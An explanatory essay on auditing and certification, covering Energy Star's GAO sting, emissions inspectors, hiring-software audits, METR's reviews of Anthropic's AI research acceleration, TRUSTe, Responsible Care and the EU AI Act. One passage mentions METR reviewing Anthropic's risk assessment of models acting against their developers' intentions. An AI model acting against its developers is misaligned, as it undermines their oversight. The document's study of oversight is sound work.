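Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, relied on manufacturers' own figures for most products until 2010. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested this system by inventing four manufacturers and 20 products. The companies consisted of websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), the program approved 15 of the products, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

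One of the approved products was a gasoline-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the program with the Department of Energy, said that probably nobody had read the description, because an automated system handled the application and the energy figures looked plausible. An air cleaner also got the label, although its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it.

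Even when officials noticed something odd, they asked the manufacturer about it. A fictitious dehumidifier was listed as 20% more efficient than any similar product with the label, so officials emailed to confirm the figure. The investigators, posing as the manufacturer, wrote back that it was correct, and the officials approved the dehumidifier.

Only four of the 20 products needed verification by a third party, and they show what makes such a requirement work:

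| Product | What the investigators did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilating fan | Claimed that the designated testing body had tested it | Officials asked the testing body, which had not, and rejected the fan |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | Applied without certification from a designated laboratory | Officials rejected the bulb |
| Air cleaner | Left the safety file number blank, then confirmed by email that the product met the standard | Officials approved it |
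| Decorative lights | Sent fake results from an invented laboratory | No answer |

The third-party testing requirement blocked the fan because an official contacted the testing body. For the air cleaner, the program accepted the manufacturer's word that it had met an outside laboratory's standard, so the requirement became a first-party one in practice. A hospital should likewise check with the outside tester that its triage software was tested, and ask the tester for the report.

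GAO showed that a determined cheat could get the label, but not how many real manufacturers cheated. Real companies have reputations to lose. Officials also pointed out that competitors tested one another's products and that the program tested some high-volume models after they went on sale. GAO did not try to fool those later checks, which sometimes worked. After competitors complained, LG reached an agreement with the Department of Energy in 2008 about how to test some of its refrigerators, though the two later went to court over it. AI companies have less chance to check each other's products because many terms of service restrict benchmarking or competitive use.

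Officials also said that the threat of prosecution deterred manufacturers from making false statements. GAO replied that the warning appeared on only some of the forms and cited the wrong part of the US Code. Signing a declaration makes it more reliable only if someone is prepared to enforce it.

The label mattered to buyers. Two of the fictitious companies received inquiries from real businesses that had found them on the Energy Star website, and federal agencies generally had to buy products with the label or a similar government designation. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the program overhauled its certification after GAO's investigation. From January 2011, EPA required manufacturers to have products tested in an approved laboratory and certified by a recognized third party before using the label. The plan for independent testing dated from December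 2009, before GAO published its findings, so the investigation probably sped up a change that EPA already wanted.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

Adding more outside checkers can make matters worse if they compete for customers. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Because the state restricted what stations could charge, they could not simply cut prices to attract business, but they could be lenient.

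A software company that fails one audit can try another auditor, much as the owner of a car that fails inspection can drive to another station. Suppose each auditor passes every sound system and wrongly passes 20% of unsound ones. If half of all systems are sound, a buyer who sees a favorable report should be 83% confident that the system is sound. But if the seller can try up to three auditors and show the buyer only a favorable report, 49% of unsound systems will get one (1 − 0.8^3). The buyer should then be only 67% confident, even though every auditor is honest and as accurate as before. This assumes that the auditors make their mistakes independently.

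For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and urgently look for ways to be paid that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, auditors could be paid from a common pool like Gujarat's. Somebody has to collect the money and assign the work, which is easier when a law requires every company to take part.

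Random assignment is also harder in AI than in pollution control. Many firms can measure soot from a chimney, but few may know how to test triage software, and some of those may have worked for the seller. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that all of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Outside auditors of AI products have had trouble getting such access. Without a right to see the product, even an honest, randomly chosen auditor might learn little.

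### Two early audits of hiring software

Two audits of hiring software from the early 2020s showed how much an audit's findings depend on the question the outside checker is asked. Pymetrics, which sold games that employers used to screen job applicants, paid for an audit by computer scientists at Northeastern University and gave them access to its source code. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues reported that the software did what it was supposed to do to satisfy the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

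This test was more thorough than a checklist because the researchers could look for mistakes in the code and ways a user might get around the safeguards. But the four-fifths rule only compares the rates at which different groups pass. A tool that picked candidates by tossing a coin would usually satisfy it. An employer would still need to know whether people who did well in the games did well in the job, and a candidate with a disability might want to know whether the games were fair to them. The published paper disclosed that some of its authors were Pymetrics employees, but their co-authorship made the separation between auditor and client harder to see.

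HireVue, which sold software for assessing job interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit the software. ORCAA examined one use of it, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. HireVue's announcement then made the result sound more general. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts of this audit as an example of how a company that controls publication can manipulate a consultant's work. They also note criticism that HireVue's focus on fairness distracted from whether its product measured anything useful.

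A company can borrow an outsider's reputation without hiring an auditor. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not cover how Clearview had obtained people's photographs, which was the subject of lawsuits and regulatory action. All three cases are closer to the coffee pot with a well-tested cord than to the alarm clock that ran on gasoline, because somebody had tested something but buyers could easily think the test covered more than it did.

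These cases are from before New York City began requiring bias audits of some hiring tools, and before outsiders had much access to the companies that build the most capable models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluation group METR has since had far more access to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in a published risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

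In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

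The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it understated how close Anthropic was to a figure that mattered under its own policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Readers of the public report had no way to know that "not yet" might mean Anthropic was close to that threshold.

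METR had objected to a self-report before. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and METR expected the public version to change. METR's agreement on other points is more informative because readers know it sometimes disagrees.

The largest review appeared on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks and took no payment, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March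 2024 and October 2025.

The figure is uncertain. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence besides benchmarks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

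Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026) suspects in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the hidden evidence strengthens the case for rapid acceleration. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and without seeing it, outsiders can't tell which interpretation they would have chosen.

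METR also did not do a back-check like those in Gujarat. By Brinsa's account, it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it analyzed Anthropic's measurements without repeating them. METR could have missed an error or omission in the company's data, but it could catch a mismatch between the data and the public report, which is probably a more common problem than invented figures.

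The terms of METR's reviews varied a good deal within three months:

| Review in 2026 | What METR used | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: the model Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few of METR's own tests | Review and edit it, with METR signing off the final version |
| October: the risk report's section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto it |
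| November: the speed of research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had |

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they changed none of their conclusions and that Anthropic made no redactions. METR (2026) likewise disclosed that Anthropic had a chance to edit the September summary. Most AI audits don't tell readers this much about a company's power to redact or edit the text.

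A company that can edit a review may soften it, which makes the published version less reliable unless the reviewer can refuse the changes, as METR could. A veto doesn't make a good review less accurate, but when no review appears, readers can't tell whether the company blocked it. Redaction leaves the verdict in place but removes the information readers need to check it. A hospital that hires its own expert to examine triage software could accept some redactions, but it should be wary of a report that the seller had the right to rewrite.

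The review also depends on Anthropic's willingness to take part. The company could decline individual requests for data, and presumably the next review altogether. METR had no fee to lose, but it could still lose Anthropic's cooperation. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers get information without the company's consent, though the public might still not see it.

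On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the previous version, it had already said that it might do so very soon, so METR's review may not have been the reason.

### What insiders do better

The people who build a system usually know most about how it fails. An engineer at the triage company may remember that the model struggles with patients who arrive by ambulance, because their records come from a different computer. An outsider might test for weeks without thinking to check this. METR needed Anthropic's staff to explain the internal figures, and a single question took about 27 weeks of one person's work. Few hospitals could pay for that much work, and few small software companies could spare the staff to answer an outside tester's questions.

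Insiders can also test earlier, when faults are easier to fix. METR's assessment of claims in the August risk report came out in November, after the company had developed newer models. An annual audit may find a fault eleven months after it appears.

Independent testers can still miss problems. Raji and colleagues point out that NIST, the US standards agency, regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. In 2019, after outside researchers had drawn attention to the problem, NIST found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. When the US Food and Drug Administration assesses medical devices that use AI, it has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks, often with limited data from past patients. A regulator might therefore approve the hospital's triage software based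 partly on the seller's tests.

Insiders who know about a fault, however, may not be free to report it. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed warnings from its own researchers about bias and misinformation. They also describe how Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Insiders may also choose questions that matter to customers and regulators over those that matter to other people. Police departments and the residents they watch can want very different things from the same software, as can hospitals and their patients.

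The strongest arrangement probably has the company run most of the tests, because it knows the system, while an outsider chooses some of them, repeats a sample and decides what to publish. This is close to the indirect verification that Lam and colleagues favor, with Gujarat's back-checks added. The arrangement would fail if the outsider only read the company's summary, as Energy Star's officials did with most of GAO's products.

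### Levels of independence and depth

"Third-party" covers such different arrangements that several proposals grade outside checks instead of just counting them. Raji and colleagues place existing third-party audits on a rough scale, from those most like a company's own work to full public inspections. A private laboratory that tests toys for their manufacturer is near the company end, and a government inspector who visits a nursing home is near the public end. Raji and colleagues compare who sets the scope, who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, what standards apply and what has to happen afterward.

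Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies with the most capable models. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is, so a deep audit with a damning conclusion could have a high level:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavier reliance on information from the company, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point |
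| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and a fuller range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out deception that would materially change the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

METR's November assessment does not fit neatly into one level. METR had the extensive non-public information associated with AAL-2, but it relied heavily on the company's records and covered one kind of risk rather than the whole company. Any single scale has this weakness, because independence and depth are separate qualities and an auditor can have much more of one than the other.

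An AI Verify report that nobody outside the company has checked would be below AAL-1, however good the tests were, because the scale starts with third-party work. If an outside firm reran the tests with its own data and read the documents behind the checklist, the result might be comparable to AAL-1 for a single product. Singapore has started to accredit firms that could do this work.

Someone also has to check that auditors deserve the grade. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees the accounting firms of US public companies. It would check auditors' work, as back-checks did in Gujarat. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI or certify products, including METR and UL Solutions, so they may benefit if more companies need audits. The paper's argument doesn't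 depend on that interest, but the interest is a reason to want evidence that the higher levels catch problems the lower ones miss.

The hospital can do a small check of its own without waiting for any of this. Suppose the seller claims its software ranks 94% of patients correctly, and the hospital runs it on 200 past patients whose cases senior doctors have already reviewed. The score would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points from chance alone, so a result of 88% would be very hard to explain as bad luck. It would be good evidence that the claim does not hold for the hospital's patients, even if the seller had reported its own test honestly. Two hundred patients would reveal much less about rare mistakes. If one patient in 20 is a true emergency, the sample contains only about ten emergencies, and software that misses 10% of emergencies has a 35% chance of getting all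 ten right.

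## Do voluntary schemes change companies' conduct or only their image?

A government that backs a voluntary testing scheme wants companies to build better products. Critics say such schemes mostly improve companies' reputations and weaken the case for binding rules. Defenders say companies learn from testing their own products even if nobody checks the results. The best evidence comes from older schemes for chemical plants and websites.

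### The case against audits

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Power, an accounting scholar, described how audits had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and environmental policy in Britain and North America. He traced their growth to political demands for accountability and argued that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver. Auditors often can't inspect the work, so they inspect the organization's controls and records, and organizations learn to produce records that are easy to audit. On this view, a triage company could keep faultless records of its testing policy even if its software missed heart attacks.

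In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers critics of his book *The Audit Society* with a theory of how keeping an audit trail shapes an organization over time. This effect could also favor self-testing, since a company that has to write down how it tests may start testing more.

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warned that AI audits without clear standards can provide false assurance, and that a company can take credit for accountability without doing the work.

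The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the tech industry, goes further in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), arguing that audits displace more fundamental rules even when outsiders carry them out. It counts a paid auditor such as Deloitte as a second party and reserves "third-party" for people with no contract with the company, such as journalists. It also cites the objection that a system might do its task perfectly and still be unjust, a problem no accuracy test can rule out. For example, a hospital could have flawless triage software and still need to ask whether software should decide who waits.

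Put together, these arguments make a four-step charge against voluntary testing:

1. The company decides what the test will cover. AI Now warns that vague audit requirements let whoever does the audit limit it to the issues that threaten them least.
2. The product gets through a weak test. AI Now expects many audits to become a "checkbox" exercise, because nobody has agreed on what counts as harm.
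3. A respected name makes the result look more convincing than it is.
4. Lawmakers feel less pressure to pass binding rules, because the industry seems to be dealing with the problem.

Some evidence supports the fourth step. At a 2022 US House hearing, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called binding AI rules premature and added, "We support voluntary frameworks like we see at NIST." The AI Now Institute points out that Microsoft, Google, Meta and other companies publicized their own auditing tools while governments were considering rules. Manheim and colleagues argue that industry-led audits and audit standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

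AI Now doesn't mention AI Verify or Singapore, and Power's book came out 25 years before AI Verify. They criticize audits in general, so applying their criticism to Singapore requires further argument. The first two steps fit fairly well, because a company using AI Verify chooses the groups, the data and the acceptable scores. The third is also plausible, because the scheme comes from a government agency and companies can mention it in their marketing.

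The fourth step is harder to show. Singapore preferred voluntary guidance before AI Verify existed, so the scheme can't have caused that preference, though it may make the preference easier to defend. IMDA says better tests would make later regulation more effective. Some companies hope to influence that regulation. In AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, the consultancy BGA describes the Foundation as an opportunity for companies to shape how AI testing and regulation develop. Companies might use that opportunity to weaken the rules, or to warn officials about rules that wouldn't work.

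Despite its "checkbox" remark, AI Now thinks that disclosing how a company manages its algorithms, and who oversees them, might achieve more than technical tests. Many of AI Verify's process checks cover these subjects, so AI Now's argument is partly a reason to publish the checklist answers and the documents behind them.

### What companies could learn

The case for self-testing is strongest for companies that are unlikely ever to be inspected. A small firm selling triage software can download AI Verify for free and find a fault before any hospital buys the product. Its staff may also learn from the toolkit, which includes what the Future of Privacy Forum describes as a "guided fairness tree", a series of questions that helps users choose suitable fairness measures. An engineer who has never compared error rates between men and women would have to think about which errors do the most harm.

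A common checklist also gives people a shared vocabulary. If the hospital and the seller both use AI Verify's definition of robustness, they can discuss whether the software is robust without first having to agree on what the word means. IMDA wanted to use companies' experience with the pilot to contribute to international standards, which could spread this benefit to companies that never used the toolkit.

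In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry, King and Lenox set out three ways a scheme without penalties might still change companies' conduct. Companies may be embarrassed to lag behind others in the scheme, their managers may come to believe in its aims, or the companies may copy methods that save money as well as reduce harm.

AI Verify's users report some changes of this kind. X0PA says it used the fairness measures to help choose the inputs for its hiring model, and Singapore Airlines says it added testing to more stages of development. The AI Verify Foundation asks for such information in its user questionnaire, which includes the item "Any actions you have taken after using AI Verify?" These accounts are evidence that self-testing can lead a company to act, but they can't show how often it does, whether the company would have acted anyway,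 or whether the product got better.

Statements from companies that have only joined the Foundation are weaker evidence. The comments IMDA collected from Google, IBM, Microsoft and other premier members date from the Foundation's launch, when the companies could only express hopes. General members often mention commercial benefits. The consultancy Avanade expects membership to build "trust and goodwill" with customers, and another member expects the Foundation's tools to reduce the time and cost of getting products to market. Many members sell AI testing, security or compliance services themselves. Their interest suggests that IMDA is succeeding in attracting an AI testing industry, which was one of its aims, but it is little evidence of how the companies that build AI behave.

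Testing can be useful even when the motive is commercial. A company that runs AI Verify to impress customers will still see the results, and it may fix the product if they are alarming.

To judge who is right, we need to separate which companies join a scheme from how the scheme changes them afterward. Suppose companies with serious faults in 10% of their products join, and testing reduces that to 8%, while companies that stay out have such faults in 5% of theirs. The scheme works, but a buyer who knew nothing else should prefer a product from a company that stayed out.

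### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry had a terrible reputation in the 1980s. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves, so companies that behave well have a reason to worry about those that don't.

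The industry's main trade association launched a program called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The program resembled AI Verify in several ways. Its ten principles and more than 100 management practices specified what companies should do but not how clean they had to be, and each company set its own targets. A company told to reduce waste could redesign a chemical process or use less paper in the office.

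Members had to assess their own progress every year and send the association a report signed by the chief executive, a stricter requirement than any in AI Verify. But no outsider had to verify the report, and in the program's first decade the association expelled no members for failing to meet the requirements. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They had data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The data came from reports of toxic emissions that US law required plants to file. Since some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, the researchers weighted each one by the size of spill that companies had to report:

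Weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds emitted ÷ reportable spill in pounds)

A pound of arsenic, with a reporting limit of one pound, therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, with a limit of 5,000. For each year, the researchers then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit:

Relative emissions = the plant's weighted emissions − the normal amount for its size and sector

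A plant with a positive score was dirtier than comparable plants. The comparison with similar plants matters because members tended to be large companies, and a large plant can emit more than a small one even if its managers are more careful.

Dirtier companies and companies in dirtier parts of the industry were more likely to be members. These companies had the most to learn, so their joining doesn't by itself count against the program. But members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than other companies. After 1990, pollution in the industry as a whole fell faster than before, while members kept improving at about their old rate.

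The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. In a test that removed any fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though the test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study covered only toxic emissions, so Responsible Care may have done more in other areas, such as worker safety or emergency planning.

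The program could also have helped companies outside it, for example by leading campaigners to put more pressure on them. In that case, a comparison of members with non-members would miss the benefit. But Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have truthfully written in a testimonial that its pollution had dropped sharply since it joined Responsible Care. Readers would have needed data on other companies to see that the program might not have caused the drop. Readers of user stories about AI Verify need the same kind of comparison.

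King and Lenox noted that industry leaders had begun to admit disappointment with Responsible Care and were moving toward third-party verification. In 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security program included third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped the program achieve its promise. If so, public emissions data helped improve the scheme after members' self-assessments had failed to do so.

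### TRUSTe

TRUSTe began certifying websites' privacy practices in the late 1990s. Sites that met its requirements could display a seal, typically on pages where customers registered or paid. The companies that founded TRUSTe preferred private certification to the privacy rules that US regulators were threatening. In 1999 the US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. This is the clearest example of the critics' fourth step, although the FTC may have had other reasons for not pursuing regulation.

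Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each online form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloaded programs on separate virtual computers to look for spyware. The table shows the results for TRUSTe and a competitor, the BBBOnLine privacy seal.

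| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have the TRUSTe seal as trustworthy ones, so a customer who saw the seal should have become slightly less confident in the site. This may have been partly because sites with download pages and sign-up forms had more ways to fail the tests and were also more likely to want a seal. But when Edelman looked only at such sites, those with the seal still did worse.

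BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves. The closer examination probably helped, but the evidence is too thin to prove it. Three of the 287 sites with the BBBOnLine seal were untrustworthy. Among 287 ordinary sites, about seven would be, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, those with the BBBOnLine seal did somewhat worse than others, though that difference could also be due to chance. BBBOnLine also stayed small, issuing 631 seals. It had a backlog of applications and eventually closed to new applicants.

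When an early version of the findings came out, TRUSTe (2006) rejected them, replying that about 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. If this is right, TRUSTe did change conduct. But Edelman's figures may also be right, because SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. For example, signing up for the "free" gifts promised by one certified site, Maxmoolah.com, led to 485 emails a week. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share customers' addresses, so it could expose them to this much email and still meet TRUSTe's requirements.

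Edelman served on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a company whose ratings competed for customers' trust, but his criticism of TRUSTe's enforcement does not depend on those ratings. TRUSTe's own records listed 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years.

TRUSTe's early members were well-known companies, and the later ones were more mixed. Judged by how sites behaved at the time of the study, none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The same could happen with AI Verify. Its best-known users are also large companies with reputations to protect, and their use of it could make the phrase "tested with AI Verify" useful to companies that deserve less trust. Nobody knows whether this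 has happened, because there is no public list of everyone who has used the toolkit.

### Do people trust labels too much?

Hundreds of companies kept renewing the TRUSTe seal, which suggests that they found it profitable. They would have had no reason to pay for it if customers had seen through it. One of them, Realty Tracker, credited the seal with an increase in registrations. Edelman also cites a study of comparison shopping sites in which sellers with seals could charge more without losing customers. He suggests that customers may be slow to notice that a seal's quality has declined, or that some may assume a seal means something.

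Trusting a seal is sometimes reasonable, and those shopping seals may have been worth paying extra for, but it is a mistake to trust a seal more than is warranted. TRUSTe prohibited people from relying on its certifications, and a customer would have had to read its terms and conditions to learn this.

People seem to respond to AI labels in much the same way. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that a label increased their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The survey did not compare good labels with empty ones, so it shows that labels can persuade people, but not that people trust them too much. It also covered ordinary users, who are probably less likely than a hospital's purchasing staff to read the report behind a label.

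AI Verify doesn't award a seal or a pass, which reduces this risk. But a company can write "tested with AI Verify" on its website, and a customer who doesn't know the scheme might assume the product passed. Researchers could test this by showing people the phrase, telling half of them that the scheme has no pass mark, and comparing how much the two groups trust the product.

### When companies keep their promises

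Some companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a 2008 study by Toffel and Short, examined US industrial plants that had committed to police their own compliance with environmental rules. On average, the plants then had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less closely. The researchers found strong evidence of both effects among plants with clean past records and none among those with bad ones.

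This result partly supports both the defenders and the critics. Self-policing could be real, and regulators could learn something about a plant's future conduct from its commitment to it. But self-policing didn't seem to reform the plants that most needed it. Regulators could tell the clean plants from the dirty ones because they had years of inspection records. A hospital looking at triage companies has no such records, so it can't tell which kind of plant a company that promises to test itself resembles.

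Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked what makes companies keep such commitments. They studied plants subject to US air pollution law and found that a plant was more likely to follow through if regulators watched it and its competitors closely. Follow-through was also more likely if the plant had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible, since a manager who volunteers in order to improve can still benefit from knowing that an inspector will visit, while one who volunteers to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Plants with poor records were again less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

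AI Verify meets the second condition because it is voluntary. Whether it meets the first depends on the industry, since regulators may watch a bank far more closely than anyone watches a company that sells hiring software. If the pattern found in factories also holds for software, the toolkit would do more good at the bank.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files of numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies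 scored zero.

A company scored zero here if it had publicly disclosed nothing that earned credit, even if its security was excellent. The study is therefore better evidence of whether outsiders could verify the promises than of whether the companies kept them. It also can't show what the commitments achieved, because some of the companies would have tested their models anyway, and there was no similar group of companies without commitments to compare them with.

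The low scores still undermine the argument that a company will keep a public promise because people can see if it doesn't. For most of these companies, outsiders could not have seen whether they protected their model weights. Wan and colleagues' transparency scores fell in 2025, which does not suggest that openness has become a habit, although the fall was partly due to stricter scoring.

### What successful schemes had

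The best-known success is in the nuclear power industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that it had advantages over Responsible Care: it had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the government's nuclear regulator backed it. Twice, the institute gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

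AI has almost none of these advantages. Thousands of companies can build a product on somebody else's model, and they compete fiercely. A triage company that delays a launch to fix a fault may lose the contract to one that didn't look for faults. The Foundation also has no regulator to which it can send a bad AI Verify report, and it would not normally see the report anyway.

According to King's later summary for the Tuck School of Business, effective voluntary programs tend to have three things: pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation; a clear and impartial check on whether members comply, often by a third party; and a forum where members can discuss and change the rules. The AI Verify Foundation provides the forum, but the scheme lets each company decide whether to have an impartial check. The pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as from hospitals that refuse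 to buy software without seeing a full report.

King and Lenox add that the people applying the pressure must be "informed outsiders", since campaigners can't shame a company for results they never see. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care because the law already required chemical plants to report their emissions in a standard form. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

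No known controlled study has measured AI Verify's effects. IMDA could run one by offering free help with testing to a random half of the companies that apply, then testing every company's product a year later on cases the companies had not seen. If 30% of products had a serious fault without the help and 20% with it, the study would need about 290 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Just over 50 companies showed interest in the scheme's first year. A smaller study could still test each product before and after the help, and record which faults the company found and which it fixed.

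## What changes when self-testing is required by law?

AI Verify lets companies assess their own products but doesn't require them to. Under the EU's AI Act, most companies that sell high-risk AI systems will also assess their own products, but they will be required to do so, sign the result and take responsibility for it. New York City has a stricter rule, which requires employers to get an independent audit of some hiring software and publish a summary, but the city barely enforced it in its first two years.

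### How self-assessment works under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices. The second is AI for listed sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing. A system's provider, usually the company that develops it, must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, security and human oversight.

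Most providers of the listed systems will judge this for themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, systems in seven of the eight areas go through "internal control", without a notified body (a government-designated outside assessor). In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes facial recognition, providers may assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which explain in technical detail how to meet the law, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If neither exists, a company selling facial recognition needs an outside assessor, but one selling hiring software can still assess itself against the law's requirements, even though no standard explains them.

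Emergency triage is also on the list, but the hospital's software would probably count as a medical device too. The seller would then have to follow the medical device procedure, which usually involves an outside body for software that influences treatment. Hiring software is a clearer example of internal control.

Its provider would start with the three checks in Annex VI of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products) meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical file, which includes test results, to decide whether the software also meets them. Finally, it confirms that the way it developed the software, and will monitor it after sale, matches the file.

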